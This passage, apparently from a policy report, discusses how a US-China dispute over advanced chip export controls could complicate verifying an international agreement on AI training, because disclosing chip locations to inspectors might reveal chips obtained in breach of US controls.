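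The United States had tightened its limits on advanced chip exports to China just before the meeting, and Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute remained unresolved. This dispute could make an agreement on training harder to verify. If China told inspectors where all its advanced chips were, the United States could use that information to find chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of US export controls.
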